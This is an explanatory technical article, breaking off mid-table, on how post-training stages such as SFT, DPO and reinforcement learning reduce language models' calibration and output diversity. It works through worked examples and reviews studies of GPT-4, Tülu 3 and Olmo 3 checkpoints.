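# Loss of calibration and output entropy after reinforcement learning, and whether language models keep their predictive knowledge

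## What are calibration and output entropy, and what could it mean for knowledge to be lost?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant in a second phase, post-training, which increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Post-trained models succeed at many more tasks than the models they came from, but they often have worse calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Their outputs also tend to resemble one another more, which researchers describe as a drop in output entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over its possible outputs.

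### From predicting text to earning reward

In the first phase, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, this loss is −Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually followed, summed over the text. A token that had probability 1/2 adds 1 bit to the loss, and a token that had probability 1% adds 6.6 bits. Overconfidence therefore increases the loss. Suppose one word follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives them those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. A model that gives the first word 99% and the second 1% has an average loss of 2.0 bits. A network with only this training is called a base model.

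Base models make poor assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same log loss as pretraining, but trains the model on requests paired with good answers, which teaches it the format of question and reply. The model's probabilities are still trained to match frequencies in text, but the text is now a much narrower body of writing.

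Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on a different objective. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The algorithm usually maximises the expected reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the policy (the model's rule for choosing outputs) and π_ref is the model at the start of this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, so a large β keeps the model close to its starting point.

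Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with a program instead of a learned judge. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts preference tuning, which optimizes against a model of taste, with RLVR, which optimizes against a unit test or an exact-match check. In the simplest case, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

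Developers combine these stages. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 prompts for RLVR. Some newer recipes train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distil them into one; according to Lambert, the Chinese model Kimi K3 merges nine. Comparing a base model with the released assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages, and researchers need intermediate checkpoints to attribute a change to reinforcement learning.

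### Calibration, and three places to read confidence

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. The property belongs to groups of answers; a single answer is simply right or wrong. Take 100 made-up forecasts:

| Confidence | Forecasts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
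| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each group: ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, where n_b of the N forecasts fall into group b. Here it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used ECE for neural-network classifiers, and most work on language models has kept it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that the result depends on how the groups are drawn, and that a model can push it towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), avoids the second problem.

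It is not obvious what "confidence" means for a language model. One candidate is the probability it assigns to tokens. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" is a natural measure of confidence in answer B. Free text is harder, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, the probability of a single claim is split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

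A second method measures confidence in the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated in this sense, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions with 70% confidence.

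The third place is the text itself, where a model can write "I am 80% sure". Users see only this and softer signals such as hedging or refusal. The three readings can differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model may have good token probabilities but poor stated confidence, or the reverse. So a finding that some training stage "destroys calibration" is incomplete until we know which reading the researchers measured.

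### Discrimination

Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly with 99% confidence each and four incorrectly with 95% confidence each. Its confidence is higher on every right answer than on any wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But its average confidence is 97.4% and its accuracy is 60%, which gives an ECE of 0.37 if all ten answers fall into one group. A second model that gives 60% confidence to each of the same ten answers is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers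 from wrong ones.

The first of these failures is much easier to repair. Someone who knows that 95% means "wrong" in this model can relabel the scale without any new information about the questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that rescaling the confidences leaves the AUROC unchanged if their order is preserved. Real models show this pattern less cleanly. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong discrimination together with high ECE across several model families. For factual questions, the literature review in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85, which is well short of perfect. In a simulation in the same paper with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

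The choice of measure can also hide the effect. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC on the grounds that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. This suits the paper's purpose, but an evaluation that relies on AUROC cannot detect a loss of calibration.

### Entropy, diversity and pass@k

The entropy of a set of options with probabilities pᵢ is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A 70/30 choice has an entropy of 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits, the same as the lowest possible log loss in the example above. A 100/0 choice has an entropy of 0. Many papers use natural logarithms, in which 0.88 bits becomes 0.61 nats. Studies of reinforcement learning usually compute the entropy at each token and average it over sampled responses to a set of prompts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes a rapid drop in this average, which researchers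 call entropy collapse, as a frequent problem in RLVR.

A model that has learned the capital of France should put nearly all its probability on Paris, so low entropy is not a fault in itself. Entropy over tokens also doesn't measure variety of meaning. If a model picks evenly among three wordings of the same answer, the entropy over wordings is 1.58 bits, but the entropy over meanings is 0. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy. The resulting measure predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy over wordings.

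A fall in token entropy could therefore mean only that the model has settled on one phrasing and one notation. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematical reasoning. They held the beginning of a solution fixed and measured how strongly the model preferred one continuation over another, both when the two differed only in wording and when they took different steps. RLVR sharpened both preferences, so the model's choice of steps narrowed as well as its wording.

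Measured diversity of meaning also depends on which outputs are counted. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only outputs of sufficient quality. By this measure, post-trained models were more diverse than base models because more of their outputs were usable. Among the usable outputs, though, those from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from models trained with SFT alone.

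Tasks with checkable answers allow a further measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample solves a problem with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@100. A model that solves every problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of only 5%, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. The first model is more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though the second can solve more of the problems when sampled many times.

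### Two things called a world model

Much of the discussion about what trained models retain uses the phrase "world model", which has two meanings. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the ability to predict what comes next in arbitrary documents. A world model in this sense is a text predictor, and log loss on unseen text measures how good it is.

In reinforcement learning, a world model is normally a model of an environment that predicts the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, from the present state and an action. In CartPole, a standard exercise, a pole is balanced on a cart. The state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), the action is a push to the left or right, and the environment model predicts the four numbers a moment later. Standard RLHF has no equivalent because, as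 Lambert explains, the prompt comes from a dataset, the language model gives one answer, and that answer does not determine the next prompt. When an agent runs commands on a computer, however, each command changes what the agent will find there.

Predicting text and modeling an environment overlap, because documents describe environments. For example, a text predictor can do better on a record of a chess game by tracking the board. But a system can do one without the other, as a chess program does when it models the game extremely well and cannot predict prose. A language model might lose the ability to predict how often journalists choose one verb over another and still predict what happens when it deletes a file. The theorems that derive a world model from competence at many goals concern environments, so they do not by themselves guarantee that a model keeps its ability to predict text.

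### Lost, hidden or unexpressed

A model can get better at tasks while its probabilities get worse. Suppose that on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model puts 70% on one answer and 30% on the other, and the favoured answer is correct on 70 of the questions. The model is calibrated. If it samples its answers, it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and with ten samples per question, the right answer turns up at least once on about 99% of them. If the model instead put 100% on the favoured answer each time, its accuracy would rise to 70%, but its entropy would fall to zero, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.30, and its pass@10 would drop to 70%.

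Real models show a version of this pattern. It has been publicly known since OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that calibration got worse after RLHF. Developers now publish little on the subject. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model families, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

In the example, the 70% figure no longer appears in the model's answers. Three things could have happened to it, and we can usefully distinguish them by what it takes to get the figure back.

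The knowledge is unexpressed if another question, format or goal brings it out without changing the weights. For example, a model might always answer "yes" but write "about 70%" when a user asks for a probability. The knowledge is hidden if no prompt works, but researchers can read it from the network's activations with a probe (a small classifier trained on them) or restore it with a small change to the weights. It is lost if the model has to learn it again from data.

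Hidden knowledge is the case with the most developed definition. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and computing the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. It does this once with scores from the model's output probabilities and once with scores from a probe of the model's internal states, and counts knowledge as hidden when the probe does clearly better. In three post-trained models, the probe's average advantage was 40% in relative terms. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The study did not include base versions of these models, so it shows that they have hidden knowledge but not that post-training caused it. A probe might also learn facts from its own training data, so the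 study tests it on facts it was not trained on.

Relearning is the usual test of whether knowledge is hidden or lost. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains models after deliberate erasure of a topic, using paragraphs about that topic that omit the answers to the test questions. Any recovery on those questions points to suppression, since the new text could not have supplied the answers. The speed of relearning also provides evidence. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version with some rules deleted. For most levels of the grammar, networks from the middle of this second training recovered the deleted rules faster than a new network learned them, which suggests that much of the structure was still there. At the lowest level, however, recovery took longer than learning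 from scratch because training first had to undo the suppression, so slow relearning is weaker evidence of loss than it might seem.

More than one category can apply at once. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trace forgetting in a small model of memory to two processes: a reversible shift common to all the old facts, which blocks access to them, and a slow, permanent erosion of individual facts. How small a "small change of weights" must be is also a matter of judgement. *Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to agree on a practical definition of knowledge in language models.

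Reinforcement learning may affect different kinds of knowledge in a base model differently. A model often needs facts to get the reward, which gives some reason to expect training to preserve them. A second way of solving a problem adds no reward if the first already works. Knowing the exact word frequencies of newspaper prose hardly helps a model get math problems right, but an agent that has to repair a program benefits a good deal from knowing what a command will do. Confidence is different because training changes the answers it applies to. If a model's accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, its confidence should rise to match, and keeping the old level would be a mistake.

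## How much calibration and variety do trained models lose, and at which stage?

The best-known measurement of lost calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer letter, A to D. It then grouped similar probabilities and computed how often the letters in each group were correct. The average gap between the probabilities and these frequencies, called the expected calibration error (ECE), was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, an increase from less than one percentage point to about seven.

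GPT-4's average exam score barely changed after RLHF. OpenAI ran both versions on the multiple-choice parts of school and professional exams, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams moved a good deal in both directions. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, for example, while AP Calculus BC fell from 66.7% to 57.8%. The nearly equal averages suggest that the model's confidence changed while its ability to pick the right answer stayed about the same, although the calibration plots use MMLU questions rather than these exams. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method and published no checkpoint between the two versions, so the plots show the combined effect of all post-training.

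### Calibration in free-text answers

Most uses of language models don't involve multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on free-text answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share that agreed in meaning as the model's confidence. They tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of math problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five examples and asked for the answer in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). In total, they ran more than 650 experiments.

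Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. A base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error, so a small model that gets few trivia questions right still assigns about the right confidence to its answers. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated on the same questions, and most of these were overconfident.

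Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a network that has only learned to predict tokens can become calibrated about meanings because miscalibration increases its log loss. Suppose that on some group of questions, 70% of a base model's samples share one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower the probability of every wording of its favoured answer until they add up to 60%, and raise everything else in proportion. If we count only the choice between the favoured answer and the rest, this would reduce the average loss on these questions from 1.00 to 0.97 bits. Pretraining minimizes log loss, so it should tend to remove miscalibration that is this easy to correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment that depends on its confidence alone, like the one above, would lower its log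 loss there.

The theorem doesn't establish that real training finds every such adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds those the model could easily learn. Whether the model can easily learn this one depends on the question. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before the wording is determined. It therefore needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris", but it doesn't need information about whether Paris is correct.

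They tested this condition on five Qwen2.5 base models, using GSM8K and all three answer styles. They trained a small set of added weights to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. The model was well calibrated where the added weights could predict this distribution. Both prediction and calibration were poor with chain of thought, and also for the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

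The same theory covers SFT, because SFT also minimises log loss. It neither predicts nor rules out calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, which optimise something else. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a base model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen because many people hold false beliefs about the answers.

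### Chain of thought breaks calibration too

Base models can lose their calibration without further training. When Nakkiran and colleagues asked them to reason step by step about math problems, the models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality. For instance, if an answer with a 60% share is right 98% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 38 points. The theory accounts for this, since a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, and so cannot adjust its first token to match it.

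This complicates the claim that reinforcement learning harms calibration. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a trained model that reasons first mixes the effects of training and reasoning. And if a model is underconfident, training that concentrates its samples on the most common answer should improve calibration, at least until the model becomes overconfident. Both errors seem to occur, since the instruction-tuned models in the study, when using chain of thought, were underconfident on the easier GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

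Reinforcement learning can also look much more harmful if researchers measure confidence before the model reasons rather than after. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares models trained by SFT, by reinforcement learning and by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's own outputs token by token. The model trained by reinforcement learning had poor calibration before it started to reason, but its confidence in finished reasoning was the most useful of the three for picking out reliable answers.

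### Following a model through its training

Most papers attribute the degradation to post-training as a whole. For example, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes it to SFT and RLHF together in its review of earlier work.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared public checkpoints from successive training stages of one lineage: the base model Mistral 7B, a version of Zephyr (an assistant built on Mistral 7B) trained with SFT only, and a version trained with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since only the DPO version had training that departs from log loss. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, and none of its models were trained with RLHF or RLVR.

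In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a longer training pipeline, that of the Tülu 3 version built on Llama 3.1 8B. At each stage, they asked the model 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%, and they also recorded the entropy at its first token. The last column below is computed from their figures.

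| Stage | First-token entropy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

The number of confident errors rose from 63 to 852, and Huang and colleagues stress this increase. But the trained model also became confident about nearly four times as many correct answers, and most of its added confidence was justified. The last column is a better guide to calibration, because it would stay flat if confidence had risen only where it should. It more than tripled. (An error rate above 5% is not by itself proof of overconfidence here, since an answer of three tokens at 95% each has a joint probability of only 86%.)

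In this lineage, unlike in the Zephyr comparison, a substantial loss already appears at SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues measure how often samples agree in meaning, whereas Huang and colleagues measure token probabilities in the single most likely answer. SFT on narrow data can also damage calibration on other questions without contradicting the theory, which predicts calibration from log loss only on text like the training data.

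The direction of the changes that Huang and colleagues report is more reliable than their exact size, because other results in the paper are inconsistent. Instruction tuning lowers accuracy on these questions in one table and raises it in another, and the count of confident errors for the same Llama base model is 38 in one place and 63 in another. The paper also follows a Zephyr lineage, whose first-token entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 with SFT and to 0.70 with DPO. This drop is steeper than Tülu 3's, even though Zephyr had no RLVR stage, but Zephyr's final answers were 30 or 40 tokens long, so the first token may often have been just the opening word of a sentence.

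Part of the overconfidence comes from the chat format and disappears without retraining when that format is removed. Huang and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the same bare prompts as the base models, without markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. This eliminated about half of the rise in confident errors in Mistral 7B (from 1,630 confident errors to 864, against 63 for the base model), about two thirds in Qwen3 8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. These counts only weakly support their conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the rise. Relatedly, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

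To compare training methods on the same data, *Know When You're Wrong* trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one with SFT, one with reinforcement learning and one with DPO. SFT gave better calibration than reinforcement learning, with an average ECE of 0.034 against 0.135, and the DPO copy resembled the reinforcement learning copy. SFT also gave a higher AUROC than reinforcement learning, at 0.879 against 0.809.

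The experiment shows that SFT can repair calibration in a model already trained with reinforcement learning, while more reinforcement learning leaves most of the error in place. It does not show that reinforcement learning caused the error, because Qwen3 had already been through reinforcement learning before the experiment began, and the further round slightly reduced its ECE as accuracy rose towards its existing confidence. The training examples also included questions about whether an answer was right, so the SFT copy had direct practice at the task.

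Evidence on larger and newer models is thinner. Huang and colleagues compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo, and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after post-training. Qwen3 14B had no fewer than Qwen3 8B. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same contrast between base and instruction-tuned versions in models of up to 72 billion parameters. But the studies that separate the training stages use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat them on the strongest current models, because the base versions and intermediate checkpoints of those models are not public.

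### Where variety disappears

The fullest record of lost variety comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with public checkpoints for every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from one base model:

- Think, which reasons before it answers, went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
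- Instruct, which answers directly, started from the SFT version of Think. It then had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and RLVR.
- RL-Zero is a set of six models that had reinforcement learning straight from the base model, with no SFT or DPO.

The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, math, creative writing and questions about contested values. For models that reason, they compared only the final answers. They converted each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and their main measure is the average distance between pairs of these vectors. A score of 0 means that all 16 outputs have the same meaning. They sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, so its outputs would vary more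 in normal use than they did here.

The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly all of the diversity it would lose during SFT. Instruct lost less at that stage because it had two rounds of SFT, a narrow one shared with Think and then a broader one that restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much of what Instruct had regained. The two lineages ended with similar levels of diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when diversity is lost, but not how much remains at the end.

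SFT can therefore increase or reduce variety. A model trained to minimise log loss learns the spread of its examples as well as their content. It learns a narrow distribution from the examples of two similar teachers, but can become more varied again if the examples come from many sources. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this with experiments on survey answers and computer programs, in which further SFT brought diversity closer to that of the target data, whether the model started with too little or too much. The paper also proves, with an argument similar to the one about calibration, that a model whose log loss is close enough to the optimum cannot have diversity far from that of the target data.

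Olmo 3 lost more variety in meaning than in wording. On average, the base model's 16 outputs were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, and the final models' to about 1.8. In creative writing, the variety of Think's word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Think's largest losses of diversity, 78% and 79%, were on questions about contested values and on TruthfulQA. The AI judge preferred both Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

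### What reinforcement learning did in Olmo 3

The averages for reinforcement learning in the table are small, but they combine different effects. In Think, this stage made the outputs more varied on most tasks, chiefly in programming and summarization. In Instruct, it usually made them less varied, and on GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's diversity in this stage alone. Grade-school math problems have a single checkable answer and usually one dominant method, and a reward for correct answers pushes the model towards that method. Both lineages had the same kind of reinforcement learning, so Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the starting point, as Think had almost no variety left before this stage.

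RL-Zero kept 93% of the variety, but this is limited evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety, because these models changed little in other ways too. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning alone might have reduced variety much more if it had raised the base model's accuracy to 93%.

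Some drops were also much larger than the average. One RL-Zero model trained with rewards for programming kept 88% of the base model's diversity, while the one trained to follow formatting instructions kept 99%. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that more specific rewards reduce diversity more, although a second programming model, trained for longer, kept more diversity than the first. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, the RL-Zero model trained on a general mix of rewards kept only about half of the base model's diversity.

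### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

Training can reduce variety just by removing mistakes, which is not a harm. A base model that gets half its math answers wrong produces many different wrong answers, and most of these disappear if training makes it nearly always right. To separate this effect from a narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. For example, if diversity fell by 0.10 over all outputs and by 0.06 over the correct ones, 60% of the drop would be narrowing among correct answers and 40% would come from the removal of mistakes.

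The split varied widely by task. Narrowing among correct outputs accounted for 83% of the drop on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, and 57–64% in math. On the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval, it accounted for 38% and less than 10%. The programming figures may be too low because the measure compares texts by their general meaning, so two correct programs for the same task score as similar even if they work differently. On a separate measure of program structure, Think's correct solutions closely resembled one another.

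The base model's correct answers varied little to begin with. On GSM8K, it got about 8.5 of 16 samples right, and these amounted to 1.7 distinct answers. The trained models got about 15 right, which amounted to between 1.3 and 1.6 distinct answers. Much of the variety that training removed from math was therefore error, but losing the rest still has practical consequences. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time and partly because its samples nearly always agreed. On TruthfulQA, the same procedure made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the popular misconception.

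### Is the narrowing in the weights or in the reasoning?

Think writes out its reasoning before each answer, which might itself make all 16 samples converge. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting the reply with an empty reasoning block, so that the model had to answer immediately. If the reasoning format caused the narrowing, this should have restored the variety.

Removing the reasoning did not restore diversity in math and programming. Diversity on GSM8K went from 0.051 to 0.052, compared with 0.172 for the base model, and on HumanEval it fell further, from 0.117 to 0.060. Accuracy dropped by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval. Since diversity did not recover without the reasoning, the results indicate that the narrowing is in the weights.

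Karouzos and colleagues' detailed results for summarization contradict their broader claim that suppressing the reasoning never restored diversity. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The quality of the news summaries fell by about half, so some of the recovered diversity may come from bad summaries. Still, these results show that a change of format can restore much of the diversity on some tasks, just as removing the chat format eliminated much of the overconfidence in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. A fall in measured diversity or calibration is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the weights have lost anything.

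### How much is due to reinforcement learning itself?

Reinforcement learning in the narrow sense did not cause most of the loss in any of the three lineages that went through every stage. In Tülu 3, RLVR accounts for 13% of the fall in first-token entropy and 29% of the rise in confident errors. In Olmo 3 Instruct, it accounts for 5 of the 66 points of diversity lost, and in Olmo 3 Think, it restored a little diversity.

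The answer changes if we count preference training along with RLVR. These recipes use DPO for preference training, where GPT-4 used RLHF. In Tülu 3, DPO and RLVR together account for 52% of the fall in entropy and 75% of the rise in confident errors. They account for 42% of the diversity lost in Instruct and, on balance, none of the diversity lost in Think. Preference training and RLVR seem to account for more of the lost calibration than of the lost variety, although the two results come from different models.

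Even these shares depend on the order of the stages. If SFT and reinforcement learning would each reduce a model's variety to about the same level, whichever comes first will appear to cause the whole loss. Think and Instruct end with similar variety, which suggests that something like this happens. None of these studies ran the stages in different orders on the same data, which would be a proper test.

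SFT may also pass on the effects of another model's reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which generated the examples for Think, had gone through extensive reinforcement learning. If that training had already narrowed their outputs, Think learned the narrowness by imitation, and the loss shown under SFT in the table began with reinforcement learning in those models. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the variety of the two models' outputs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

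The RLVR stage was small in these lineages. After SFT on more than two million examples, Olmo 3 used about 105,000 RLVR prompts, and Tülu 3 used fewer. Developers now devote far more of their training to reinforcement learning, and papers on longer RLVR runs report much steeper falls in entropy than Tülu 3's. The 37% that Instruct lost on GSM8K is probably a better indication of how such training affects the tasks it rewards than the 5-point average over 15 tasks, most of which were not rewarded.

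## Why does training for reward reduce both?

In pretraining, a language model's probabilities are forecasts of the next token, and the log loss is lowest when they match the real frequencies. In reinforcement learning, the same probabilities determine how often the model gives each answer, and the training algorithm changes them to increase the average reward. The probabilities that maximize reward are usually different from the ones that forecast best.

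### One question and two answers

The 70/30 example from the first section shows why. Among cases that the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right in 70% and answer B in the other 30%, and a right answer earns 1. If the model answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The success rate is 58% at p = 0.7, where the model is calibrated. At p = 1, the success rate rises to 70%, but entropy falls to zero and the calibration error rises to 0.30.

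The expected reward is linear in p. Each percentage point of probability that moves from B to A adds 0.4 percentage points to the success rate, whether p is 50% or 99%, so the expected reward is highest at p = 1, while log loss is lowest at p = 0.7. With more than two answers, the expected reward is still an average of their success rates weighted by probability, so it is highest when the best answer has all the probability. More generally, in a finite decision process, some policy that never randomizes is optimal. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) treat this result as trivial in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*.

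The optimal policy would be the same if A were right in 60% or 95% of cases. Behaviour on this one goal therefore shows only that A is the better answer, but behaviour on many different goals can show that A is right 70% of the time, as a later section explains.

Real models also lose some entropy because they learn to tell the cases apart, which is an improvement. The example shows only what happens when the model has nothing more to learn about the cases.

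The straight line also depends on scoring one answer at a time. If the model gives two independent answers and earns the reward when at least one is right, the expected reward becomes 1 − 0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p². This is highest at p = 0.7, where the model succeeds 79% of the time, compared with 70% if it always answers A. With ten answers, the best p is about 0.52. Petrenko and colleagues mention recent algorithms that directly optimize this measure, called pass@k, but standard RLVR scores each answer separately.

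### The penalty for leaving the base model

RLHF usually maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyses training with this objective. The policy that maximizes it is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y and r(y) is the answer's expected reward.

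The two-answer case shows where the formula comes from. Let the reference model be the calibrated one, with 70% on A, and let the rewards be the success rates, 0.7 and 0.3. Moving a little probability from B to A gains 0.4 in reward per unit moved. It also increases the penalty, at a rate of β times the gap between the new log odds of A and the old ones. At the optimum, the gain and the cost are equal:

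ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.4/β

With β = 0.1, the last term is 4. The odds of A rise from 2.33:1 to about 127:1, which is a probability of 99.2%.

| β | Probability of A | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 58% | 0 |
| 1 | 77.7% | 61.1% | 0.08 |
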